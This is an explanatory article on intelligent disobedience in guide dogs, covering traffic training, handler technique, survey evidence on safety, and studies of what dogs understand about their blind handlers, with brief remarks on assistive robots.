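# Intelligent disobedience in guide dogs and assistive robots

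## How a guide dog and its handler divide the work

Intelligent disobedience means refusing or departing from a command because carrying it out would harm the person who gave it. The standard example is a guide dog that stays where it is when its blind handler orders it to cross a road and a car is coming. Schools train the dogs to do this, and since the late 1970s engineers have tried to build the same behaviour into robots that guide or assist people. The disobedience makes sense only in light of what a guide dog does when it obeys, which is a narrower job than most people suppose.

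### Who decides what

The handler, the blind or visually impaired person who directs the dog, does the navigating. A guide dog cannot read a map and does not know the way to the shops, according to Hadley, an American organisation that teaches people with sight loss. So the handler keeps the route in mind and tells the dog where to turn, one turn at a time. The dog guides the handler through the next few metres. *Interference with the work of guide dogs in public* (2024), a survey report, lists the dog's functions as avoiding obstacles, stopping at kerbs and stairs, getting safely across streets, keeping to a mostly straight line and finding particular places or objects.

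A guide dog must leave room for a body much taller than its own, which makes avoiding obstacles harder. In the 1920s, Dorothy Harrison Eustis, an American who bred working dogs in Switzerland, visited a German guide dog school at Potsdam and followed one of its blind students through the town. Her account, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *The Post Article That Launched the Seeing Eye Program* (2016), describes barriers across the footpaths, each a single bar at the height of a man's waist, with narrow gaps for pedestrians. The dog could have walked under the bar, but it led the man through the gap.

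Handlers also have to learn their part of the work. Scouting (1936), the magazine of the Boy Scouts of America, asked Scouts to take practice walks with blind people who had applied for a dog but were not yet fit enough for the month of instruction at the school. The blind person would usually begin by asking to go past the post office, round the block and home, which left every turn to the Scout. The Scout was to accept only the commands "forward", "right" and "left". If the blind person said "forward" where "left" was correct, the Scout was to go forward, because a dog would.

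At a road crossing, the handler decides when to go, and the dog watches for cars that make it unsafe. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from The Seeing Eye, the oldest existing guide dog school, sets out the procedure. The handler stands at the kerb and listens until traffic is moving parallel to the crossing, when the cars that would cut across the handler's path should have a red light. The handler then says "forward", while the dog watches for vehicles that break the pattern, such as a car turning right on red or a driver running the light. Handlers don't ask their dogs to read the traffic light, and dogs are red–green colour-blind, but Michelle Barlak of The Seeing Eye told the American Kennel Club that many people believe the dog reads it.

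The handler usually has to direct the dog to a destination several blocks away, but some dogs can find a nearby target themselves. A guide dog does not respond to an order like "take me to the bus stop", according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Mobility, Key to Independence*, a chapter of Frances Koestler's history of blindness in the United States. Yet Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead* summarises interviews with 63 British handlers, some of whom were proud of dogs that had found a door, a shop counter or a bin without training for that particular one. Eustis's man in Potsdam ordered his dog to take him to the tobacco shop, but she does not record whether he also gave the turns. During and after the First World War, the French army tried training dogs on their masters' daily routes so that they could walk to a named place on command, but Koestler reports that the scheme soon died out.

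### The harness and the commands

The handler walks beside the dog's hindquarters, holding a stiff handle fixed to its harness, and feels what the dog is doing through the handle. Eustis explained that the Potsdam dogs went at a fast walk so that the man would notice at once when they slowed for an obstacle. *Guide Dog Class Lecture*, which the Californian school Guide Dogs for the Blind gives to its new handlers, recommends a slight backward pull on the handle at all times. According to the lecture, the dog is on duty only once the handler has taken the handle and spoken a command.

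The command "forward" means that the dog should start moving and hold its line until it meets an obstacle or a change in elevation. A dog that halts at a kerb after "forward" has therefore obeyed completely. The dog can disobey only at the next step, when the handler has found the kerb, listened to the traffic and said "forward" again.

Handlers say "hop up" to get a stalled or slow dog moving. Guide Dogs for the Blind, which spells it "hopp-up", uses it in three ways: to bring the handler closer to a step or obstacle just out of reach, to return the dog's attention to its work, and to make the dog walk faster. The handler distinguishes these uses only by tone of voice. Gretchen Brown, a handler, gave the first two meanings in *list of guide dog commands and what they do* (2023), posted to the mailing list of the National Association of Guide Dog Users. Other schools use different commands.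 For example, *Guidework Commands* (2023), from the Ohio school Pilot Dogs, has "let's go" instead.

The handler also has to let the dog move first. Guide Dogs for the Blind tells handlers to resist the urge to step off as they speak, and to wait until the dog has moved into the harness. At a kerb, the dog steps down and the person follows. Jack Humphrey, head trainer at The Seeing Eye in the 1930s, told his apprentices that a dog that waited for the man to start was unsafe, because a blind man cannot know when it is safe to start. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* recounts this from his lecture notes. Because the handler waits, neither of them moves unless the dog acts on the command.

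### What counts as intelligent disobedience

The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes intelligent disobedience as the dog's decision to go against a direct command when safety is at risk. Guide Dogs for the Blind puts it more mildly, describing a command as a request that the dog will sometimes refuse if it is unsafe or impossible. In both descriptions, the reason for the disobedience matters as much as the act. A dog that stands still after "forward" may have seen a van, smelled a sandwich or misread its handler's posture, and these feel much the same to the handler through the handle.

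Ordinary steering is the easiest part of the dog's work to distinguish from intelligent disobedience. Pilot Dogs' *Obstacles* (2023) uses the term "partial obstacle" for anything that blocks some of the path but leaves room to pass. The dog adjusts its line early, and the handler feels a smooth sideways movement. If the only way round leads into the street, the dog should stop at the kerb and wait for another "forward". In both cases the dog is still obeying, since "forward" never meant walking into things. A dog that scrapes its handler along a wall has made a mistake, and the handler should mark it immediately with an abrupt stop and a spoken alert, according to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on guidework errors.

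A distracted dog disobeys for its own reasons. For mild distraction, Pilot Dogs uses the command "straight", said sharply when the handler feels the dog drifting towards something interesting. For worse cases, Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Managing Your Guide Dog* describes standing silent and still for ten seconds before going on, and correcting the dog with the word "no" or brief pressure on the collar at the moment it goes wrong. A handler who mistakes a justified refusal for distraction will wrongly correct the dog.

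A dog may also fail to follow a command that it has not understood. Handlers give much of a command with their feet and shoulders, and if these movements conflict with the words, the dog may follow the movements instead. For example, a dog may not turn right if the handler asks without slowing down, because it would have to cross in front of the handler's moving feet. The handler can fix this by stopping before asking again.

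Pilot Dogs teaches handlers a drill called footwork for finding out why the dog has stopped. The handler slides one foot along the ground to just past the dog's front paws, feeling for an obstacle. If there is nothing, the handler reaches further with the other foot. If that finds nothing either, the handler says "let's go", the dog takes a step, and the search resumes. This works well for a kerb or a plank, but it cannot detect a moving car, and at a crossing the handler will feel only the kerb they already knew about. The handler can listen again and wait, but beyond that, as Barlak said, the owner must trust the dog.

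The handler has to keep that trust after an occasional false refusal, when the dog refuses a safe command. The British handlers in the Faunalytics summary valued a dog that needed telling only once, and they also gained confidence when a dog rightly ignored them for safety. A dog that often refused for no reason would need telling repeatedly, and its refusals would not give them confidence.

### Refusal and override

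A guide dog can show intelligent disobedience by refusing to act on a command or by overriding it. The Seeing Eye gives the example of a dog that refuses when its handler orders it to step off a subway platform and no train is there. In an override, the dog does something other than what the handler commanded, by steering, pulling back or blocking. Hadley gives the example of a dog that blocks its handler from stepping into the street in front of a car the handler did not hear.

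Refusal is usually enough, because the handler is waiting for the dog to move. When the handler is already moving, the dog must override them by pulling or blocking. This is harder than refusing because the dog must not only detect that something is wrong but also choose a movement and physically impose it on the handler. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. NYU Journalism describes a handler named Bennett taking The Seeing Eye's final exam, in which a van drives at her and her dog, Payton. Payton only halted, but Bennett felt the halt as a jolt in the harness and stepped back onto the kerb.

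### From Potsdam to The Seeing Eye

Dogs led blind people for centuries before anyone trained them systematically. Koestler found a rigid guide harness in an Austrian textbook of 1819. Koestler also found an 1872 London treatise in which William Hanks Levy, who was blind, praised dogs that crossed roads "only when quite safe". Organised schools began during the First World War, when Germany started training shepherd dogs for blinded soldiers. Eustis published her article on Potsdam in November 1927. Morris Frank, a young blind insurance salesman in Nashville who depended on paid helpers to get to work, learned of the article and wrote to ask for a dog.

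Frank trained in Switzerland the following spring with a German shepherd called Buddy. According to The Seeing Eye's *Our History*, the pair crossed a dangerous New York street in front of a crowd of reporters on 11 June 1928, and Frank sent Eustis a one-word telegram, "Success". Frank and Eustis incorporated The Seeing Eye in Nashville on 29 January 1929 and moved it to New Jersey in 1931. Vanderbilt University's *Through Buddy's Eyes* (2010) includes Frank's later recollection that Buddy was allowed in Nashville's restaurants and streetcars.

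Guide dogs practised disobedience before it had a name. Eustis wrote in 1927 that the dog needed perfect obedience "and yet he cannot be a machine", and that it sat down for approaching traffic, but she had no special term for this. The historian Aparna Nair, in Nursing Clio's *The Joy of My Life* (2018), likewise describes interwar dogs learning to disobey a handler who was directing them into traffic. The idea's first appearance in print is usually dated to a Hartford Courant article of July 1936, but its headline mentions only dogs that "think for sightless". Two months later, Scouting printed a photograph of a dog holding back while a blind man steps off ahead of it, but the caption doesn't name the behaviour either. The phrase "intelligent disobedience" may be slightly older than both, as *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* credits it to The Seeing Eye and cites a New York Herald Tribune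 report of 4 April 1935.

Koestler described all nine American schools of 1972 as teaching intelligent disobedience in essentially the same way, and schools in California and Israel teach it today. The Seeing Eye still presents it as the principle that separates its training from other programmes, which is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

### Authority on one side, sight on the other

In general terms, the handler is a principal, who gives commands, and the dog is a subordinate, which is meant to carry them out. The principal has the authority and knows the goal, but the subordinate perceives the danger. Neither can hand its share of the work to the other, because the dog can't describe an approaching van and the handler can't look up to check for one. The dog therefore has to disobey a command that would lead the handler into the van's path, but if it acted on its own view of every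 situation, the handler would have no control over the walk.

Guide dog schools allow a narrow exception to obedience. Koestler wrote that the dog departs from a specific command only when obeying might put the person at risk, and that the handler decides everything else. This raises the questions of how trainers teach the exception to an animal trained to obey, and whether the dog understands the danger to the person. For a robot, someone has to specify the exception, including what counts as a danger and the level of confidence required before the robot refuses a command. Some people who use assistive robots can see. A wheelchair user heading for a steep ramp may know exactly how steep it is, in which case disobedience cannot be justified on the ground that the user cannot perceive the hazard.

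## The dog that refuses to cross: how traffic training works

A handler can take a refusal as a warning only if the dog normally obeys. Schools therefore teach obedience first, then kerbs and stationary obstacles, and finally staged encounters with moving vehicles.

### From the kerb to the moving car

Leader Dog, a school in Michigan, takes its dogs back from volunteer puppy raisers at 12 to 15 months old and trains them in four phases of about a month each. Each instructor starts with about eight dogs. In the first month the dogs review sitting, staying and walking on a loose lead, wear the harness for the first time and begin to stop at kerbs. The second month covers straight lines, turns, obstacles and stopping for traffic, in quiet neighbourhoods and on a busier main street. Training in intelligent disobedience comes in the third month, when the instructor says "forward" with a vehicle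 or other hazard in the way. In the fourth month the dogs work in Detroit, where they have to cope with several moving cars at once.

Ordinary traffic is hard to train with because the instructor can't make a car arrive at the moment of the command or count on it to stop if the dog makes a mistake. Schools therefore use their own cars. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Focus on the Phases* (2023) describes choreographed routes on which an experienced staff member drives a training vehicle out in front of the dog. The instructor teaches the dog to stop at a safe distance from the car. The dog may then have to wait, back up or speed ahead, depending on what the driver does, and it practises these responses many times.

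Trainers use "traffic check" to mean both such an encounter and the dog's response, which Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) defines as any action a dog takes to avoid a moving vehicle. *Training Phases*, a puppy-raising club's outline of a guide dog programme, lists "natural" traffic checks, presumably with ordinary cars, before the formal training begins. Trainers at the Israel Guide Dog Center also stage reversing cars, sudden drops in the pavement, and an electric scooter that passes silently just as the handler says "forward".

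Instructors then test the dogs while wearing a blindfold. Leader Dog does this once in the second month and again at the end of training, on a less familiar route with harder obstacles. A spotter follows both times for safety. The blindfold makes the instructor depend on the dog. It probably also removes cues that the dog would not get later, since an instructor who sees a car coming may hesitate or tense up, and dogs follow their handlers' bodies as well as their words. A dog that scores well is ready for class, though the school does not state a pass mark.

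In class the dog learns to work with its handler, who learns to follow it. For the first two days at Leader Dog, the instructor plays the dog, holding the harness and leading the client around. The client then trains with the real dog for the rest of the three-week course, starting on quiet streets and moving to busier ones. Guide Dogs for the Blind also includes traffic checks in its class. In *Traffic*, Hingson recalls that a veteran of the training department drove the car for the checks on the sixth day of his course there.

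### Correction and reward

In Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the trainer Pat Miller describes how schools used to teach refusal. Two or three decades ago, trainers walked dogs into moving cars to teach them to stop for traffic, and rapped a cane on obstacles to frighten the dogs away from them. A dog trained this way learns to hold back from cars and barriers because something unpleasant has happened near them. Miller reports that many dogs dropped out.

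In the modern method Miller describes, the trainer first teaches the dog to respond very reliably to "forward", clicking and then giving a treat for each correct start. The trainer then brings the dog to a barrier, ditch or low branch, says "forward", and clicks before the dog takes a step. Next the trainer touches the obstacle, so that the dog connects it with the reward for staying still, and encourages the dog to find a way round. The trainer introduces narrow gaps later and traffic last. The dog learns that the correct response to "forward" may be to start or to stay still, depending on what is in front of it.

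Handlers can do traffic training themselves. In *clicker training*, a post to a guide dog users' mailing list, Rox describes starting with a person pushing a cart more and more aggressively, then adding children on bicycles and people on skates, and finally a car, with a friend's help. Rox, who is deafblind, spends more time on this training than most handlers do and reports never having had a dog walk into a car.

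With either method, a trainer can get the right behaviour without knowing how the dog understands it. Miller suspects that self-preservation helps with cars and cliffs, but it can't explain why a dog stops for a branch it could easily walk under, so she concludes that the dog must be judging the gap from the person's point of view. Experiments are needed to settle that claim about dog cognition.

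Guide Dogs for the Blind began moving its training department to clickers in 2006. *Guide Dogs for the Blind changes training methods* (Richmond, 2014) reports that about 45 to 50 percent of dogs entering formal training qualified as guides under the old method, compared with between 60 and 85 percent under clicker training. The school had first tried clickers on two dogs that its other trainers considered difficult, and within a week both had gone from listless to eager.

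These figures do not show that reward-trained dogs are better at refusing. Graduation depends on much more than traffic work, and the two rates come from different periods, so changes in breeding or selection may explain some of the rise. Michele Pouliot, who gave the figures, also led the change and taught at a clicker-training academy. A fair test would give dogs trained by each method the same traffic checks, but nobody seems to have published one.

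### What the handler does when the dog reacts

Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches new handlers to expect any of five responses to a moving car. The dog may stop, back up, keep its pace, speed up, or watch the car without any other obvious response. Dogs differ in how much room they want, and some back up in a straight line while others curve. The school calls all of these responses appropriate. Keeping pace can be safer than stopping if the car is going to pass behind the pair, so a handler who feels the dog carry on should not assume that it missed the car.

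When the dog reacts, the handler should follow its movement. Pilot Dogs tells handlers to stay calm and keep facing the way they were going, which is hard when stepping backwards without sight. Immediately afterwards, the handler should praise the dog only with words, because it still needs to watch the car. If the pair are in the middle of the road, the handler can let the dog finish crossing on its own initiative or say "curb" to send it to the far side. Pilot Dogs adds that the dog may need some encouragement to start again once the car has gone.

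Guide Dogs for the Blind also tells handlers to check their orientation if they may have turned slightly while backing up, because they could then walk into the junction instead of across the road. Handlers stroke the dog and give it treats only once both are safely out of the street.

### One crossing, second by second

Suppose a handler is waiting to cross a side street in a country where people drive on the right. The traffic on the main road beside them starts to move, which is the signal they were listening for. One of those cars is about to turn right, across their path. It is 20 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second, so it will reach the crossing in four seconds. The handler can easily miss it, because its noise is part of the traffic noise they use as their signal to cross.

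The handler says "forward", but the dog sees a car and stays where it is. One second later, the handler has felt no pull through the harness and is still on the kerb.

At two seconds, an impatient handler says "hop up". This would be the right command if a pigeon had distracted the dog, but here the dog should keep refusing. If it obeyed and the pair set off at 1.3 metres per second, they would be 2.6 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, well inside the 3.5-metre-wide lane.

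At four seconds the car crosses in front of them, and by six it has gone. The handler should listen again before giving a new "forward", because the light may be about to change. Guide Dogs for the Blind warns that at some junctions a single waiting car may hold the light for only seven seconds. Even without a delay, the dog and handler would cover only about nine metres in that time at this pace, less than three lanes. At such a junction the handler should wait for the next cycle.

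Miller writes that the dog should refuse however strongly the handler urges it on, and some dogs do. In *She's a dog at the end of the day* (Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues, 2017), a British handler says their dog refused "forward" twice because a car was indicating. Eitan, a graduate of the Israel Guide Dog Center, heard the beep of a pedestrian signal in Tel Aviv and gave the command. His dog, Luna, didn't move, and when he tried again she backed up slightly. A motorcycle then ran the red light. These stories show that a dog can resist a repeated command, but not how often dogs do, because a handler whose dog gave way is less likely to appear on a school's website and may not have survived to be interviewed.

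The Israel Guide Dog Center teaches handlers not to insist when the dog refuses. This is good advice at a road crossing, even though the dog may only be distracted, because a handler who overrides a justified refusal may walk in front of a car, while waiting unnecessarily takes a few seconds or one cycle of the lights.

Over time, a handler who insists also trains the dog to stop refusing. Pilot Dogs warns against stepping off the curb while saying "forward", pushing the dog with the harness or pulling it into the road by the leash. These actions teach the dog that the handler wants an instant response and that checking for cars is no longer its job.

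Pilot Dogs gives handlers a drill to maintain the dog's refusal, which they are meant to practise about once per walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches in the near lane, and says "forward" just before it crosses in front of them. The handler leaves out the hand signal, because the driver might think the pair are about to cross and stop for them. If the dog stays put, the handler praises it gently. If it tries to move, the handler pulls back on the handle and says "No, watch!", so guide dog work still involves correction. Once the road is clear, the handler gives a normal "forward" with the hand signal. The school forbids practising with traffic in the far lane, because handlers would have to walk into the road.

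Too much of this practice can make some dogs "stick" at kerbs, and Pilot Dogs tells their handlers to drop the drill for a few days. Miller, however, cites trainers who report that learning to refuse doesn't affect a dog's willingness to go when the way is clear. That may be true of most dogs, but the school's warning suggests that rewarding refusals can lead some to refuse when it is safe to cross.

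### Stairs, platform edges and blocked pavements

At the top of a staircase, as at a kerb, the dog stops and waits for a second "forward" before going down. It also stops at the edge of a railway platform, but if there is no train it must refuse the second "forward", however often the handler repeats it. Guide Dogs for the Blind introduces stairs and escalators before staged traffic, and *Training Phases* places platform training in the phase after formal traffic work begins.

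Guide dogs need the same judgement for smaller drops. The Israel Guide Dog Center gives the example of a handler who tells the dog to board a bus that has stopped too far from the kerb. The dog sees the gap and stops. Boarding a bus is usually safe, so the dog has to base its refusal on the size of the gap.

Schools disagree about how much a dog should do when something blocks the whole pavement. Guide Dogs for the Blind, which calls this a total barricade, wants the dog to keep straight and bring the handler close enough to touch the obstacle. The dog should not normally make a right-angle turn without a command, because the handler would lose track of the route. After reaching the obstacle, the handler turns the dog towards the street, listens to the traffic, and says "forward" to have the dog step off the kerb. The pair walk around the obstacle in the road, staying as close to it as they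 can, and step back onto the pavement once they are past it.

The Israel Guide Dog Center counts it as intelligent disobedience when a dog chooses a safe detour around construction by itself. This saves the handler work, but the dog makes a navigational decision that would otherwise belong to the handler. Guide Dogs for the Blind allows a limited version. A dog told to turn towards the street may take a gap that lets it pass without leaving the pavement, and the school regards this as good initiative.

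### How well it works

Nobody seems to have published how often guide dogs correctly disobey dangerous commands, or how often they refuse safe ones. The Seeing Eye claims to have the most rigorous traffic training of any guide dog school but offers no figure to support this, and Pilot Dogs tells its handlers that a correct response "can never be guaranteed".

The schools' tests can't fill the gap, because a dog meets too few cars in them. If a dog responds correctly to ten staged cars out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent by the usual 95 percent standard. To show that a dog fails less than about 1 percent of the time, a school would need some 300 checks without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to a careful driver on a planned route.

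Handlers' accounts are encouraging but imprecise. When Craigon and colleagues asked owners for an example of pleasing behaviour, in the 63 telephone interviews that Faunalytics summarised, the most common answer was safe behaviour in traffic. Other owners said their dogs were unpredictable around cars, which they put down to fear, distraction or being close to home. Craigon and colleagues did not try to count failures, and they interviewed only people who had a working dog at the time. This excluded anyone waiting for a new dog after theirs had recently been retired for bad traffic work.

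The largest set of figures comes from Japan, where the national federation of guide dog schools sent questionnaires to 716 guide dog users in October 2016 and received 540 valid replies (The Japan Times, 2016). The respondents had used guide dogs for an average of 8.8 years. Of the 540 respondents, 309 (57 percent) said they had narrowly avoided an accident or injury at a road junction or railway crossing, and 213 (39 percent) had done so on a station platform. In answer to another question, 114 (21 percent) said they had lost their footing at a platform edge or become trapped in the gap beside an incoming train. Thirty respondents (5.6 percent) had fallen onto the tracks.

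A near miss may be a case in which the dog did its job, so the 57 percent is not necessarily a failure rate. Eitan's motorcycle would be an example. The falls are easier to interpret. If each of the thirty people fell once, while using a dog, that is about one fall for every 160 years of guide dog use.

A 2011 survey by the Japan Federation of the Blind found that two in five visually impaired people had ever fallen from a platform, according to Japan Press Weekly. That is about seven times the share among the guide dog users. The two surveys covered different people, though, and neither report includes how often or for how many years the respondents had used trains. The dogs may well prevent falls, but we can't tell how many from this comparison.

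The federation ran its survey because a 55-year-old man with a guide dog had fallen from a Tokyo subway platform that August and been killed by a train. Japan Today's *man with guide dog killed after falling off platform* reports that the dog stayed on the platform, unharmed. Accessible Japan's *Blind Man Falls to Death at Tokyo Subway Station* describes pillars down the middle of the platform that left only about a metre on either side. The man was walking nearer the track than his dog, though handlers customarily keep the dog between themselves and the rails. A dog trained to refuse "forward" at an edge has no command to refuse when its handler drifts sideways while walking along the platform. It would have to override him, which is much harder when he is between it and the track. Japan's blind organisations responded by asking for platform gates and more station staff.

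Other surveys cover all blind pedestrians, so they show how dangerous the roads are but not what a guide dog does about it. *Road Safety for Pedestrians’ Who Are Blind or Have Low Vision* (Oxley, Liu and colleagues, 2012) reports a Monash University survey of more than 600 people in Australia. One in twelve had been hit by a vehicle or a cyclist within five years, according to Victoria Walks' *Vision impaired walkers*. Figures from charities' campaigns need particular care. The British charity Guide Dogs once announced that cyclists had hit one in four of London's guide dogs, but it later withdrew the claim, according to a note on road.cc's *1 in 4 guide dogs in London have been struck*.

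### Quiet vehicles

Handlers listen to traffic to judge when to cross, which is harder with quiet electric and hybrid cars, but the dog can still see them. The Seeing Eye's *Pedestrian Safety* describes dogs as well prepared to react to quiet cars but adds that sight does not remove the risk. It cites an insurance study of 2002–10 models in which hybrids were up to 20 percent more likely than conventional versions of the same cars to be in crashes that injured pedestrians. That figure covers pedestrians in general, most of whom can see.

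There is very little evidence on dog teams. Liu, Fitzharris and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of electric / hybrid vehicles and bicycles on pedestrians*, surveyed 246 Australians who were blind or had low vision, 30 of whom relied mainly on a guide dog when they walked with assistance. Of the whole sample, 86 people (35 percent) had experienced a collision or near-collision with an electric or hybrid vehicle, and 20 of them had been hit. Thirty-six of the 86 were without human company at the time, and fewer than five of those had a dog with them. So people with guide dogs do have these incidents, but the numbers are far too small to show whether they have them less often.

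In the same survey, these incidents happened most often on the footpath, more often than at any kind of crossing. A refusal is not enough there, because the handler is already walking and the dog has to override them, perhaps because a car is coming out of a driveway.

Regulators have started to restore some of the vehicle sound that handlers lost. Hybrid and electric vehicles made for the American market since March 2021 must emit a motor-like noise at speeds up to 19 miles per hour. Australia announced a similar rule in April 2024, which Blind Citizens Australia (2024) welcomed.

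### Is the dog only a backup?

Many people who work with guide dogs say that the handler's own judgement of the traffic keeps the pair safe, and that the dog is there for the occasional mistake. They object to the idea that the dog decides when it is safe to cross, an impression that stories of dogs saving their handlers can give. Libby Clegg, a Paralympic sprinter with a guide dog, said in PoliticsHome's *stop the quiet danger blighting our road safety* that she relies on hearing cars to judge when to cross, and that quiet ones terrify her. Liu and colleagues recommended that orientation and mobility instructors, who teach blind people to travel independently, train them to recognise the sounds of electric cars, which would improve their judgement with or without a dog.

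The schools mostly agree, and leave the decision to cross with the handler. Pilot Dogs tells handlers that guide dogs once gave some safety in virtually any traffic but have not for a long time, and that dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are. The schools do object to the word "only". Guide Dogs for the Blind reminds handlers that the dog may judge a situation differently from them, and listening to the traffic pattern will not help a handler predict a driver who breaks it.

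Both sides have a point, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a handler sets off at the wrong moment once in 100 crossings, and the dog misses the car in one of every ten such cases, the pair walk into danger once in 1,000 crossings, assuming the two errors are independent. That is a tenth of the handler's risk without the dog. But if the handler trusts the dog so much that they stop listening for traffic, and a car is coming at one crossing in five, the pair walk into danger once in 50 crossings, even though the dog misses cars no more often than before.

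The dog's and handler's errors may not be independent, either. Rain, darkness or a parked van could make the same car hard for both to detect, and the dog would then help less than the multiplication suggests. A deafblind handler such as Rox may hear little or nothing of the traffic, so the dog has to do much more than catch occasional mistakes.

In practice, the schools do not ask handlers to rely heavily on the dog. Pilot Dogs advises them to use light-controlled crossings even when this means a detour, and to accept a stranger's offer of help at a road they normally cross alone.

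## What guide dogs understand about their handlers

A guide dog that stays on the kerb while a car goes by may understand that its handler can't see the car. Or it may have learned in training to stop for moving cars, without knowing anything about its handler's eyesight. The dog would behave the same way in either case, so stories about dogs refusing to cross can't show which explanation is right.

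Popular accounts tend to credit the dog with understanding. The Israel Guide Dog Center writes that a dog needs discernment to challenge its handler, and Miller inferred from dogs' avoidance of low branches that they judge a gap from the person's point of view. BBC Science Focus' *Do guide dogs know that their master is blind?* is more cautious, saying that dogs probably have no concept of blindness but can learn what a blind person needs help with.

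The way schools teach refusal also gives some reason for doubt. Leader Dog mentions blindfolds only for its tests, so its dogs seem to learn to refuse commands from instructors who can see the car. A dog that refused only when it thought the person had missed the car would have no reason to refuse these instructors.

### Who leads whom

Naderi, Miklósi, Dóka and Csányi (2001) studied how the initiative passes between blind people and their dogs. They followed British and Hungarian owners on half-hour walks around their own neighbourhoods and noted whether the dog or the person started each action. The dogs were more often the ones to start avoiding an obstacle or stepping up, while the owners started other kinds of action. One partner rarely kept the initiative for long.

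The team then tested guide dogs with their blind owners and pet dogs with blindfolded owners on an obstacle course. The pets had no guide training but did surprisingly well, though less professionally than the guide dogs, according to *Factors Contributing to Successful Spontaneous Dog–Human Cooperation* (2023). So some of what a guide dog does comes easily to dogs in general. But a pet that walks round a barrier takes its owner along on the lead, whether or not it has noticed the blindfold. To find out whether the blindfold affected the dogs' behaviour, the team would have needed to run the same course with owners who could see.

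In a 2002 follow-up, Naderi's team added police dogs and measured how attached each dog was to its owner. Guide, pet and police dogs differed in how well they led but showed no detectable difference in attachment. This counts against the idea that guide dogs lead well because they are unusually attached to their owners.

### Asking a blind person for food

Gaunet (2008) came closer to testing what the dogs know about blindness. She compared nine guide dogs that had blind owners with nine pet dogs that had sighted owners. Each dog learned to get food from a container and then, with its owner nearby, could no longer reach the food. A dog that knew its owner was blind should use sound or touch instead of looks to get help. But the guide dogs gazed at their owners, looked back and forth between owner and container, vocalised and made contact no differently from the pet dogs.

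The groups differed in one behaviour, which Gaunet had not seen described before: some dogs licked their mouths noisily. Seven of the nine guide dogs did this, against two of the nine pets, and the guide dogs did it longer and more often. Gaunet concluded that guide dogs don't know their owners are blind, though the licking might suggest they do, and that they had picked up the habit incidentally. A sighted owner may respond to a dog that is only staring at the cupboard, but a blind owner responds only once there is something to hear, and so rewards the noise. With nine dogs in each group, a split at least this uneven would turn up by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the groups differ.

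Later studies also found no difference between guide dogs and pet dogs. Gaunet (2010) had owners ask 12 guide dogs and 12 pet dogs to fetch a toy that was out of reach, then handed each dog either the toy or an unfamiliar object. Dogs that got the wrong object kept trying to show their owners where the toy was, and guide dogs did so in the same way as pets. Ittyerah and Gaunet, in *The response of guide dogs and pet dogs (Canis familiaris) to cues* (2009), tested communication from owner to dog through pointing and gazing, and the two groups again responded alike.

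These experiments were small, and a failure to find a difference among 18 or 24 dogs doesn't prove that none exists. Guide dogs may also look at a blind person's face out of habit. Ittyerah and Gaunet point out that guide dogs grow up among sighted people and still meet many of them after placement. Because looking at faces works on almost everyone else in the dog's life, the dog might keep doing it even if it had noticed that its owner never looks back.

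Austria requires an independent authority to certify every guide dog, and each candidate guides first its familiar trainer and then a blind tester it has never met. *Balancing Objectivity and Welfare* (2025) reports that dogs turned round more often with the tester, possibly for reassurance, though their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were no higher. Because the tester was both blind and a stranger, we can't tell which the dogs were reacting to. In Finland, Astrid Huopalainen and Suvi Satama interviewed handlers and shadowed them at work, and they describe guide dogs as active providers of care, according to Optometry Times' *Research highlights guide dogs' decision-making in supporting visually-impaired handlers* (2026). Their work is evidence of what the partnership is like for people, but it can't show what the dog has in mind.

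### What dogs work out about seeing

Pet dogs are good at noticing whether a sighted person is paying attention. Gácsi, Miklósi and colleagues (2004), in *Are readers of our face readers of our minds?*, distinguish two ways an animal could do this. It could respond to outward cues, such as visible eyes or head direction, or it could represent the person's mental state. Researchers designed most later experiments to separate these possibilities.

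Huber and Lonardo (2023) conclude from a review of the evidence in *Canine perspective-taking* that pet dogs may well be sensitive to what people see, know and believe. In one test, an experimenter asked each of 47 dogs to bring a toy. The dog could see two toys, one behind a transparent barrier and one behind an opaque barrier. Dogs brought the toy behind the transparent barrier in about 73 percent of trials when it was the only one the experimenter could see, but in about 52 percent when the experimenter could see both. In another test, 20 dogs could steal forbidden food from a noisy container or a silent one. Of the dogs that went for food, all chose the silent container when the experimenter looked away, compared with 40 percent when she was watching. The same test would suit guide dogs, because a dog that understood blindness should treat its handler like the person looking away.

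Dogs also seem to distinguish people who know something from people who don't. Catala, Mang and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following*, had two people point 16 dogs to different containers when only one of the people had been able to see where the food went. The dogs followed the informed person more often, in 56 to 72 percent of trials depending on the set-up, even when both people had looked in the same direction.

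In a 2021 experiment with 260 dogs, described in Huber and Lonardo's review, a person pointed to the wrong container. Dogs followed the advice more often when the person was mistaken about where the food was (48 percent) than when she had seen it move (29 percent). Terriers did the reverse, and there is no settled explanation for this.

Other results go against mind reading. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024), dogs found out for themselves whether new barriers were see-through, but did not use this experience to work out what a person behind one could see. This kind of test is important because the person gives no outward cue. In *Canine perspective taking* (2025), dogs had to anticipate the behaviour of a human they couldn't see, and the experimenters acknowledge that a previously learned rule would explain the data as well as perspective-taking. Lea and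 Osthaus (2018), in *In what sense are dogs special?*, accept some evidence of perspective-taking but note that not all dogs show it.

A blind handler is a harder case than any of these. With sighted people, dogs rely on open eyes, a face turned towards the object and a clear line of view, but a blind person may provide all of these cues too. A dog that reads people well could therefore assume its handler is sighted, which would fit Gaunet's results. To recognise that the handler is blind, the dog would have to infer it from how the handler behaves over weeks or months, and none of these experiments shows a guide dog doing that.

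Deception might be a sign that guide dogs take their handlers' perspective. Magnus (2014), in *The role of trust in binding the perspectives of guide dogs*, mentions dogs that lead the handler to something that interests the dog, so smoothly that the handler doesn't notice. Magnus concedes that the handler may just not have been paying attention. Handlers often take their dogs' perspective. One German handler told Magnus that you have to "think like a dog", which means predicting what will catch the dog's interest and giving it a different cue first.

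### The branch and the cart

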